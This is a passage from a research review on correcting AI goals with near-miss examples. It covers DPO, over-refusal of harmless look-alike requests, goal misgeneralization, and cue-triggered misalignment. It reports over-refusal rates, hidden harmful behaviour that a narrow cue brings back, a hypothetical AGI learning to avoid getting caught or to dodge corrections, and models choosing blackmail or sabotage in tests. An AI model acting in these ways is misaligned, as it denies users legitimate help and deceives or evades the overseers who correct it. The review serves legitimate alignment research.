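When Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs grouped by edit distance, the preferred answers usually became more likely, even when the wording was very similar. This result counts against an earlier explanation by Pal and colleagues (2024), who linked the problem to answers that differ by only a few edits. Near-miss pairs would be especially risky if that were the main cause.

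A measure based on the network's internal state predicted the problem much better. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the network's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

Pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of the preferred answer. Two refusals generally scored higher than a refusal paired with a compliant answer. So "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that", despite differing by only one word, may make a safer pair than two polite refusals. The effect depends on how the network represents the difference between the answers, which a trainer can't judge from the text alone.

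Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. It worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding a term that directly trains the model to produce the preferred answers. But this filter could discard pairs that teach subtle distinctions the trainer wants the model to learn, such as the difference between a curt refusal and a helpful one.

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, penalizes the model if a preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this method shares DPO's problem, and confirms in experiments that DPO can shift probability to answers outside the training data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that DPO has no way to make a good answer more likely if the pairs don't include it. A trainer can therefore correct a mistake without teaching the model a good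 alternative.

The mix of pairs also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 points. Its model has only one adjustable number, and any change that makes the second-best answer more likely makes the best answer less likely. Starting from equal probabilities, training with DPO on unequal numbers of each comparison reduced the best answer's probability to 21% and the average reward from 1 to 0.895. With equal numbers, DPO raised the best answer's probability to 48%. So too many corrections of one mistake could reverse a preference that other pairs express correctly.

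Another way to use a small correction is to train only on the corrected words. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) keeps the model's text up to the mistake and trains the model to continue with the replacement. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss can't fall while the replacement becomes less likely, but it doesn't explicitly penalize the original mistake. The two approaches still need a systematic comparison.

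### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Safety training offers a practical test of near misses in which the requests differ slightly instead of the answers. A model should refuse to help someone commit murder but should explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that has learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous will refuse both.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that as training makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model also refuses more harmless requests that look similar. They measured how similarly training on each kind would change the network. The similarity stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so learning to refuse one kind also made the model more likely to refuse the other.

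*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) tested matched political requests, where the model had to refuse manipulation or targeted persuasion but answer similar factual questions. In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B only on harmful political requests raised its refusal rate from 2% to 74% on a general set of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless.

In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful requests to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. This means about 443 fewer needless refusals and 64 fewer justified ones. They didn't test adding an equal number of unrelated harmless requests, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to close matching. All the pairs concerned politics, so the model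 might also have learned an exception that applies only to politics.

A test with closer and looser edits gives better evidence that similarity matters. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn harmful training requests into harmless ones with as few changes as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to legally retrieve documents from one. The researchers compared 248 of these edited requests with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, using a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been removed.

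| Harmless training examples | Look-alikes refused | Database questions refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before safety training | 16.8% | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary instructions | 99.9% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| 248 minimal edits | 59.2% | 5.4% | 8.0% |

The edits prevented many needless refusals, especially of database questions, with far fewer examples. But the model still refused most of the difficult look-alikes, and it answered more harmful requests than it did after training with ordinary instructions. The difference was larger with reinforcement learning, where the model answered 25.3% of harmful requests after training with edits, compared with 8.2% after training with ordinary instructions.

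Xue and colleagues then made the harmless examples less similar to the original harmful requests. On a set of general questions, needless refusals rose from 21.1% with the closest edits to 54.6% and 60.3% with two looser versions. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. Closer edits therefore prevented more needless refusals, but partly by making the model less likely to refuse in general.

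Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones helped much less in Lu and colleagues' experiments than in Xue and colleagues'. With 250 of these look-alikes in the training data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of harmless requests on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, up from 34%. Llama-3-8B stayed at 59%. The look-alikes weren't edits of the harmful training requests and made up only about 1% of the data, which may explain the smaller effect.

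The same 250 look-alikes were more useful in a separate stage before safety training. Lu and colleagues trained part of the network to represent them differently from 500 harmful requests, then applied the usual safety training. Qwen then answered 71% of the OR-Bench requests, and Llama answered 85%. They responded safely to 94% and 91% of harmful requests, close to the 95% and 93% from ordinary safety training. The extra stage slightly reduced answer quality. Still, the results show that how a network uses contrasting examples can matter as much as which examples it receives.

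Some requests have no clear label because the same words could come from a chemist or a poisoner. No small edit to such a request can show the model whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) trains models to give the most helpful answer that safety allows. Compared with training on refusals, this method improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and kept it similar on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. With this approach, a useful near-miss pair would be two answers to the same request, such as a general explanation of a poison and one that also gives the dose.

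## Does a correction replace the wrong goal or add an exception to it?

When a system behaves well on corrected cases, training may have replaced its old goal or only added an exception to it. López-Ávila and colleagues' model, for example, may have become more likely to answer political questions but not other questions.

Suppose an agent in the coin game always runs to the right end of the level. The trainer adds levels in which the coin lies elsewhere. These levels all happen to have a snowy background, while the ordinary ones have grass. After more training, the agent collects the coin in the snowy levels. If its goal is now the coin, it will also collect a misplaced coin on grass. If it has learned "go to the right end, except in snow", it will run past that coin. With any other combination of background and coin position, the agent would behave the same way under either goal.

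An exception that covered every misplaced coin would be equivalent to the new goal, so the difference matters only if the exception is narrower. An agent might also stay attracted to the right end of the level while becoming attracted to the coin. Its choice would then depend on which attraction is stronger in a given level.

### Training on one object, then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied what remains of an earlier goal after an agent learns a new one. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was +1 for reaching it and -0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all.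 The mazes contained only one object at a time, so these agents never had to choose between two.

The test required that choice for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape the agents had never seen. For each pair, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

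P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. "No object" has a score of zero by definition, so an agent usually ignores an object with a negative score.

No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To test whether the agents' preferences were consistent, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, although nothing in their training had required this.

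Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature to see how strongly that feature attracted an agent. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

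Other agents have favoured colour, including Langosco and colleagues' agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces that preference to an arbitrary choice of colour channel in the image, based on over 1,000 agents. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so their averages are more reliable than the results for any single agent.

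### What remained of the first goal

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and this pattern held across the two-stage agents. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Its average error was 0.151 when it used both stages and 0.204 when it used only the last one, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error only to 0.153, so the first goal strongly affected the agents' choices, though its place in the sequence usually made little difference.

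Order mattered more when the two goals shared a feature. Agents trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than agents trained on the red cross alone. Some agents' rewards didn't dip when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature they already pursued. To a trainer watching the reward, these agents would have appeared to master the new goal at once.

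The second stage never corrected the first goal, so that goal's persistence doesn't show that corrections fail. An agent that kept the goal of reaching blue diamonds lost no reward for it, because the maze contained only a red cross.

### Why an old preference blocks a new one

Brown and Young's model explains this blocking with simple geometry. Each feature has a value, which measures how strongly it attracts the agent, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. If the agent learns about colour and shape equally fast, each feature changes by

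(target − object's current value) / 2.

Suppose the goal is a red cross, with a target value of 4. An agent that starts with no preferences ends with a value of 2 for red and 2 for crosses. Another agent already has a value of 3 for red from earlier training. Its value for a red cross starts 1 short of the target, so its value for red rises to 3.5 and its value for crosses to just 0.5.

On a graph with an agent's value for red on one axis and its value for crosses on the other, the pairs that add up to 4 form a straight line. Training moves each agent to the nearest point on that line, called its projection. Both agents then pursue the red cross equally well, but when choosing between a blue cross and a red ring, the first is indifferent, while the second picks the red ring about 95% of the time.

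In practice, agents don't learn all features equally fast. According to the numbers Brown and Young fitted to their agents, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to the cross shape as to the color red.

### A second object that shares a feature

Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that earned no reward. A red diamond beside a red cross resembles a near miss, because only the shape differs. They don't report separate results for agents trained with distractors that shared a feature with the goal, but their model predicts how such agents would behave.

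Let p_g, p_d and p₀ be the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal, the distractor or neither. In the simplest version of the model, each training step raises the values of the goal's features in proportion to 1 − p_g and lowers the values of the distractor's features in proportion to p_d. A feature that both share undergoes both changes, so its value changes in proportion to 1 − p_g − p_d = p₀ and never falls.

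The table applies this rule to an agent that values red at 2 and everything else at 0. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the full rule multiplies each row by its own positive number.

| Goal | Distractor | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue diamond | +0.21 | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Red cross | Red diamond | +0.06 | +0.53 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Blue cross | Red diamond | −0.79 | +0.89 | −0.79 | +0.89 |

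With the unrelated distractor in the first row, the agent learns as much about red as about crosses. With the near miss in the second row, it learns mostly about shape, as Winston would have hoped. It comes to prefer crosses to diamonds, but it keeps its attraction to red and will still pursue other red objects when no cross is present.

Red loses value only in the third row, where the rewarded object isn't red and the unrewarded one is. The reward model in "Humans" similarly stopped relying on the yellow bar only after training on rescues in which the bar stayed still.

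Some evidence supports the rule. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors to within an error of 0.154, about as low as its error on the full data. However, this error is an average over many kinds of distractor, and distractors in these mazes only delayed the agent. A real penalty for touching the red diamond might lower the value of red as well.

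### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

Language models can show the same pattern on a larger scale. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate. All three greatly reduced harmful answers in standard tests, and often eliminated them. But after each one, some harmful behaviour returned when a question resembled the original training data.

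Their recipe experiment comes closest to near misses. In the training data, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

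None of the safe recipes was for a fish dish, so they could not have taught the model to stop poisoning fish. They taught it that the bad behaviour didn't apply to other dishes. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a safe version of a poisoned fish recipe, which would have been a real correction.

Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. GPT-4o was first trained to write insecure code and then trained on 10,000 harmless conversations. When asked to answer in a format that resembled code, it gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time, all to two of the eight questions. When it was instead trained on a single mixed dataset containing 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3%.

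Dubiński and colleagues summarize earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which more misbehaviour remained after training. Safety training on chat-like requests removed misbehaviour in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The cues that bring back bad behaviour can be hard to guess. In one experiment, researchers trained models on examples that would normally make them adopt Hitler's persona, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to contain the effect. Without any instruction, the models rarely claimed to be Hitler. But many did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so the exception followed the instruction's wording more closely than its meaning.

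These models learned bad behaviour directly from bad examples, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. The experiments used fairly small amounts of fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem. Still, the experiments show that a model can pass standard tests while keeping a broad tendency to behave badly that a narrow cue triggers.

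Inspecting a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may not show whether a correction removed the old goal. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose behaviour researchers had changed by editing their weights. Further training could largely undo the change in behaviour, yet it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Training changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but almost none of that change reversed the edit. An old goal could likewise leave traces in the weights after it stopped affecting behaviour, or it could still be able to return.

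### Too little correction or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) argues that adding more corrections when a few leave part of the old goal in place has its own danger. He considers a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) with one process that learns facts about the world and another that adjusts the AGI's desires to fit its reward. In his view, goal misgeneralization occurs when training fails to update the desires, while specification gaming occurs when training updates them but makes them worse.

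More training makes an AGI's desires fit the reward more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. Suppose people penalize an AGI whenever they notice that it has misled them. It could learn "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". Byrnes expects it to learn "don't get caught" first, because people's annoyance depends directly on whether they notice. Stopping training early wouldn't help in that case, since the desire would be wrong from the start.

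Byrnes finds it more promising to update desires only in certain situations. He suggests that people learn compassion from contact with others but don't unlearn it when those others are absent. A trainer could similarly use near misses only where the outcome is easy to see. But the AGI would then have to extend concepts such as "helpfulness" to situations where their usual features no longer go together, and Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes. An AGI that understood its own training might also avoid the cases that would correct it, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start to want them.

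One commenter replies that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions because they have absorbed moral ideas from human culture. If so, a near miss might only have to select a concept the model already has, which should take far less training than building one. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are "basically fine" and attributes this mostly to their imitation of human text. He expects reinforcement learning to influence later systems more, and he expects a different kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation to emerge eventually.

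The reply is a good reason to doubt that mistakes with unfamiliar cases are inevitable. It is less reassuring about corrections that only add an exception, because the models that gave harmful answers about fishing trips had also learned from human culture. Another commenter points out that an AGI could have both of Byrnes's problems at once. It might keep a proxy goal in situations where it was never corrected and learn to seek the trainer's approval in situations where it was.

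### Cases that would tell the explanations apart

A test of the agent corrected in snowy levels needs to include misplaced coins on backgrounds where the coin was never misplaced in training. It should also vary the agent's distance from the coin and from the right end of the level, since an agent attracted to both may take the coin only when the coin is close.

| Test level | Coin replaced the old goal | Exception for snow | Attracted to both |
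|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, misplaced coin | takes the coin | takes the coin | usually takes the coin |
| Grass, coin near, right end far | takes the coin | runs to the end | takes the coin |
| Grass, coin far, right end near | takes the coin | runs to the end | may run to the end |
| Desert, coin far, right end near | takes the coin | probably runs to the end | may run to the end |

The coin should lie off the route to the right end, or an agent that ignores it could pick it up by accident. Some levels should contain no coin, to show how strongly the agent still tends to go to the right end without a competing goal.

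Researchers would also need to run the test on agents trained from the start with misplaced coins on every background. If those agents also run past distant coins, the corrected agent may be failing because the level is difficult rather than because it kept its old goal. Each kind of agent should be trained with several random seeds, because changing only the seed can change which feature an agent prefers.

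Background is only one feature that might mark an exception. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 combinations to test for each position of the coin, and the fishing-trip and roleplay results suggest that the tester may not have listed the feature that marks the exception.

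## What can be done when the trainer does not know which feature is misleading?

A trainer who knows what makes an outcome good can build a near miss without knowing which feature is misleading. Workers did this when they edited film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues.

Varied positive examples are harder to produce because the trainer has to guess which features to vary. In the coin game, the trainer must realise that the coin's position might matter before moving it to rule out "touch the coin at the right end". The search for high-regret levels by Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids some of this guesswork, but only if the agent can train in levels where the intended and misleading goals lead to different behaviour.

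### Predictors that disagree

A network trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand could sort them by animal or by background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads have to fit the labelled pictures, but training uses a second, unlabelled set to push them towards different rules. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, though one picture, such as a cow in the desert, can be enough. The method keeps the head that gets more of these pictures right.

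Lee and colleagues minimize the mutual information between the two heads, which measures how much one head's answer helps predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse its answers on the unlabelled pictures. Suppose the unlabelled set has 25 pictures of each combination of animal and background. A head that sorts by animal and a head that sorts by background agree on half of them, and their mutual information is zero. If both heads sort by animal, their mutual information is one bit, whether they always agree or always disagree.

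In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures was on water and every landbird was on land. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method | Worst-combination accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The better of two separate networks, chosen using labels | 36.0% |
| The better of two heads trained to differ, chosen using labels | 82.4% |

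Labels barely helped with the separate networks, probably because both networks relied on the background. Heads trained to differ did better with four labels than two methods that retrained an ordinary network did with 128.

The pictures that the heads disagree on don't have to be near misses. A cow in the desert may differ from every training picture in many ways, but its label still rules out one of the two rules because the heads give different answers. Chen and colleagues' search for informative comparisons relies on a similar idea.

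The method's main weakness is that the unlabelled data must contain the missing combinations. If a trainer had only ordinary CoinRun levels, no picture would show a coin away from the right end. The combinations also need to be fairly common. If 90% of the unlabelled animals had their usual background, the animal and background heads would share about 0.53 bits of information, which training would penalize.

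One of the heads must also learn the right rule. On photographs of celebrities, the method's worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An earlier method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it using labels for the misleading feature, but 40.6% when they couldn't. The disagreement method therefore did better when nobody had identified that feature, although it still made many errors. A mistaken labeller could also choose the wrong head, so this approach doesn't remove the approval goal.

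### Asking for help during the task

If cases that distinguish the intended goal from the misleading feature first appear after training, an agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the right end of each level and a second with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second acted as its mentor and chose its next action.

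The first agent asked for help when it was more uncertain about which action to take than it usually was in training. This improved its score, even when it asked rarely. But it seldom asked when it came across the coin. It usually asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, when it had already made the mistake that the help was supposed to prevent.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual game images or unusual internal states in the agent. This worked better than measuring uncertainty about actions. But an agent that asked for help just as often, at random times, did about as well as the best version of this method and clearly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Random requests probably brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

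Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, to see whether the timing could be improved. These policies had access to the test levels, so they show what might be possible but are not a practical solution. Both did much better than asking at random, but in different ways.

| Information used to decide | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
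| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| First agent's internal state | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that used the image asked when the coin appeared. The other tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, apparently without using the coin. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the first agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agents responded somewhat to a moved coin, so this may not be true of every such agent. Still, an agent can't use a feature it has learned to ignore to recognise a distinguishing case.

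The experiment also didn't penalize the agent for asking for help. It didn't retrain the agent on the mentor's answers either, so the help changed what the agent did in that level but not the goal it would pursue without a mentor.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies agents that learn from a mentor's answers and ask less and less often. Its theory assumes that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Near misses are difficult for such a learner because a small change can reverse the right answer, as with "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" The assumption can still hold if the measure of similarity places those requests far apart, but such a measure already captures the distinction that a near miss would teach.

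### Would a capable agent ask anyway?

A more hopeful argument is that capable agents will resolve the ambiguity themselves. To do science, an agent must notice when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and find an experiment that separates them. Such an agent should realise, when it sees a coin in the middle of a level, that its past rewards fit both "touch the coin" and "go to the right end". It could then try each goal or ask a person. On this view, an agent too weak to do this would also be too weak to improve itself, and so would be less dangerous.

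But an agent can understand the ambiguity and still have no reason to ask. Suppose it gives probability p to the coin being its goal and 1 − p to the right end. Pursuing the correct goal is worth 1, pursuing the other is worth 0, and asking costs c. If it doesn't ask, it expects to get the larger of p and 1 − p. If it asks and receives a correct answer, it gets 1 − c. It should therefore ask only when

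c < min(p, 1 − p).

At p = 0.5, asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.5. An agent already committed to reaching the right-hand end has p = 0 and won't accept any penalty to ask. It could have p = 0 even if it knew that its trainer wanted the coin, because p measures the agent's uncertainty about what it should pursue, not about what its trainer wants.

The sphere agent that Shah and colleagues tested shows that having the information isn't enough either. But that agent couldn't do science, so its behaviour doesn't show what a more capable agent would do. The hopeful argument also has to assume that training produces an agent whose goal remains open to correction, which greater reasoning ability alone doesn't ensure.

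### Asking people which features matter

A person who can't list every misleading feature may still be able to say why one example is better than another. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of feedback with pairs alone. The task was to learn which mushrooms a person prefers. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and the preference depended on one, three or all six of them.

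In the fullest version, a person chose the better of two mushrooms, compared them feature by feature, and said which features mattered. The method assumed that any feature the person left out was irrelevant to that choice. It then swapped the two mushrooms' values for the omitted features and kept the label.

Suppose someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one and gives its colour as the reason. The method adds a comparison in which a heavy green mushroom is preferred to a light red one, so weight no longer predicts the preferred mushroom across the two comparisons. If a pair differs in five irrelevant features, swapping them in every combination turns one comparison into 2⁵ = 32, including the original, so the explanation supplies variation that would otherwise take many positive examples.

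With simulated answers, the fullest version learned more accurate rewards from fewer pairs than any other version, and the version that used only pairs did worst. The fullest version's advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Comparing individual features and describing the important ones each helped on its own. But the versions with these additions also collected more information about each pair, so they may not need fewer answers overall.

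A study with 36 people gave similar results. The 12 who gave the fullest feedback didn't take significantly longer than the 12 who only compared pairs. Surprisingly, people who compared features without describing which mattered did take longer, and the groups may have been too small for a reliable comparison. The researchers had also told everyone which features made a mushroom tasty, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the reasons for their own preferences. The method also assumes that each feature contributes separately to the reward.

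People find it hard to identify why a machine failed. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people to explain a simulated robot arm's failures from its behaviour alone, and none did better than chance. Their method instead uses a minimal edit to show what the robot relies on.

Suppose a robot can fetch a ceramic mug but crashes when the mug is glass. The user demonstrates the correct movement once. A program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot's existing policy produce the same movement, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one. The user sees both results and decides whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with mugs of different materials and retrains the robot on the copies.

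In a study with 20 people, seeing these edits made participants significantly better at identifying the cause of failure in all three simulated tasks. More accurate answers made retraining more efficient. When a feature did matter to the assigned goal, participants recognised this 79% of the time, so the edits didn't lead them to dismiss every feature as irrelevant. The other 21% of answers could have taught the robot to ignore something important.

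This method makes it easier to find a misleading feature, but only among features the program can edit. The program needs a list of these features, a realistic image editor and enough time to try the possible changes. If the robot fails because of something not on the list, the search can't produce the right comparison.

### Letting a language model suggest the feature

A language model could help extend the list. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent to find cheese near one corner of a maze. They showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour and asked how the agent's goal might fail in other settings. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent could confuse the cheese with the cheese's location.

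The researchers then placed the cheese throughout the maze, recorded the agent's behaviour, and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of attempts. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which guided the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. For seven of the tested region sizes, the resulting agent performed better with cheese anywhere in the maze than one that continued training on the original reward.

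The feedback helped when the two goals led to different places in some of the original mazes, because it could give those mazes more influence. If the cheese had always been in the corner square, both goals led to the same place and the feedback didn't help.

GPT-4 was right 77% of the time when judging whether a route reached the cheese, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. So a supervisor may not need to be able to do the task. But GPT-4 suggested many possible failures, including ones involving location, moving walls and larger mazes. The researchers acted only on the one about location, which they already knew was important. Someone who didn't know that would have had to test the whole list.

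Language models can also turn a person's instruction into a list of relevant features. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from demonstrations of a robot carrying a mug. The robot's state was 19 numbers, including the positions of its hand, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marked which numbers mattered.

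During training, the method added random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalized the reward model if its score changed. For one state s, the penalty is

sum over irrelevant numbers j of |r(s with j changed) − r(s)|.

With the penalty, the reward model could still use a number that GPT-4o had wrongly marked irrelevant if the demonstrations strongly supported it. The penalty worked better than deleting every marked number. A model that received the same instructions without the penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable accuracy.

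Vague instructions caused more errors. For "Stay away", GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest route between the same two points and tried to infer what the person was avoiding. It found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Comparing the routes helped interpret the instruction, which in turn narrowed down which differences between them mattered. Even after this step, GPT-4o missed about 12% of the relevant numbers. When it missed one, the penalty would push the reward model to ignore something the person cared about.

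### Instructions that change what examples teach

A written instruction can change what a language model learns from the same training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had scores from 0 to 2. The test reviews reversed this pattern.

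During training, the researchers told the model to give higher scores to reviews about ambience, then left this instruction out during the test. The model relied much less on ambience than one trained on the same reviews without the instruction. The best wording of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away the unwanted behaviour. Suppose 90% of the answers in the training data are biased, but the model initially gives biased answers 10% of the time. The pressure to change is proportional to log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. If an instruction already raises the model's rate to 80%, that value falls to log(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.12, so training does much less to make the model biased when the instruction is absent.

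The trainer still has to name the right feature. In the restaurant experiment, instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse. Small changes in wording could matter too. In another experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced later flattery far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented it better afterwards. Trainers can use this finding to choose the wording, but only if they already know which problem they want to prevent.

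The model may also still be capable of the unwanted behaviour. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that a model may learn to show this behaviour only when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues found that such cues triggered unwanted behaviour in models trained with similar instructions. An instruction can therefore limit when the behaviour appears without teaching the model the intended behaviour.

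### Reasons as well as good examples

Explaining what the trainer wants might work even when nobody knows what caused the bad behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4. In tests where the model had a strong goal and could achieve it through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

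Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of a model declining opportunities to misbehave similar to those in the evaluation, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated responses with added instructions to consider matters such as honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. These examples more often explained why the model declined, and training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

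This is evidence that reasons can add something to examples of correct behaviour, much as a lecture helped Schwartz and Bransford's students after they had studied contrasting cases. However, the added instructions could also have changed the responses in other ways. The experiment compared good examples with and without better reasoning. It did not compare reasons with near misses, because neither dataset paired the good response with a minimally different bad one.

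In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the model gave them advice based on Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The model never faced such an opportunity itself in these examples. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of examples resembling those tests, and gave better results on a broader assessment. The trainers didn't need to work out which details of the original tests set off the bad behaviour.

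The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. The unrevised answers also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so that instruction alone wasn't enough.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. This combination lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

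OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 230,000 documents that described AI systems choosing to behave well and explained why they had not behaved badly. It trained a second model on documents about systems behaving badly, and gave a third no training at this stage. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

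The documents affected answers to questions that closely resembled them, but in realistic conversations good examples had no consistent advantage over bad ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On several tests, the model given documents about bad behaviour did better than the one given documents about good behaviour.

These experiments used different documents, models and later training, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning targeted harmful behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. A written description may help most when later training rewards the same principles, but it can't be relied on to keep guiding a model through training that rewards only success at other tasks.
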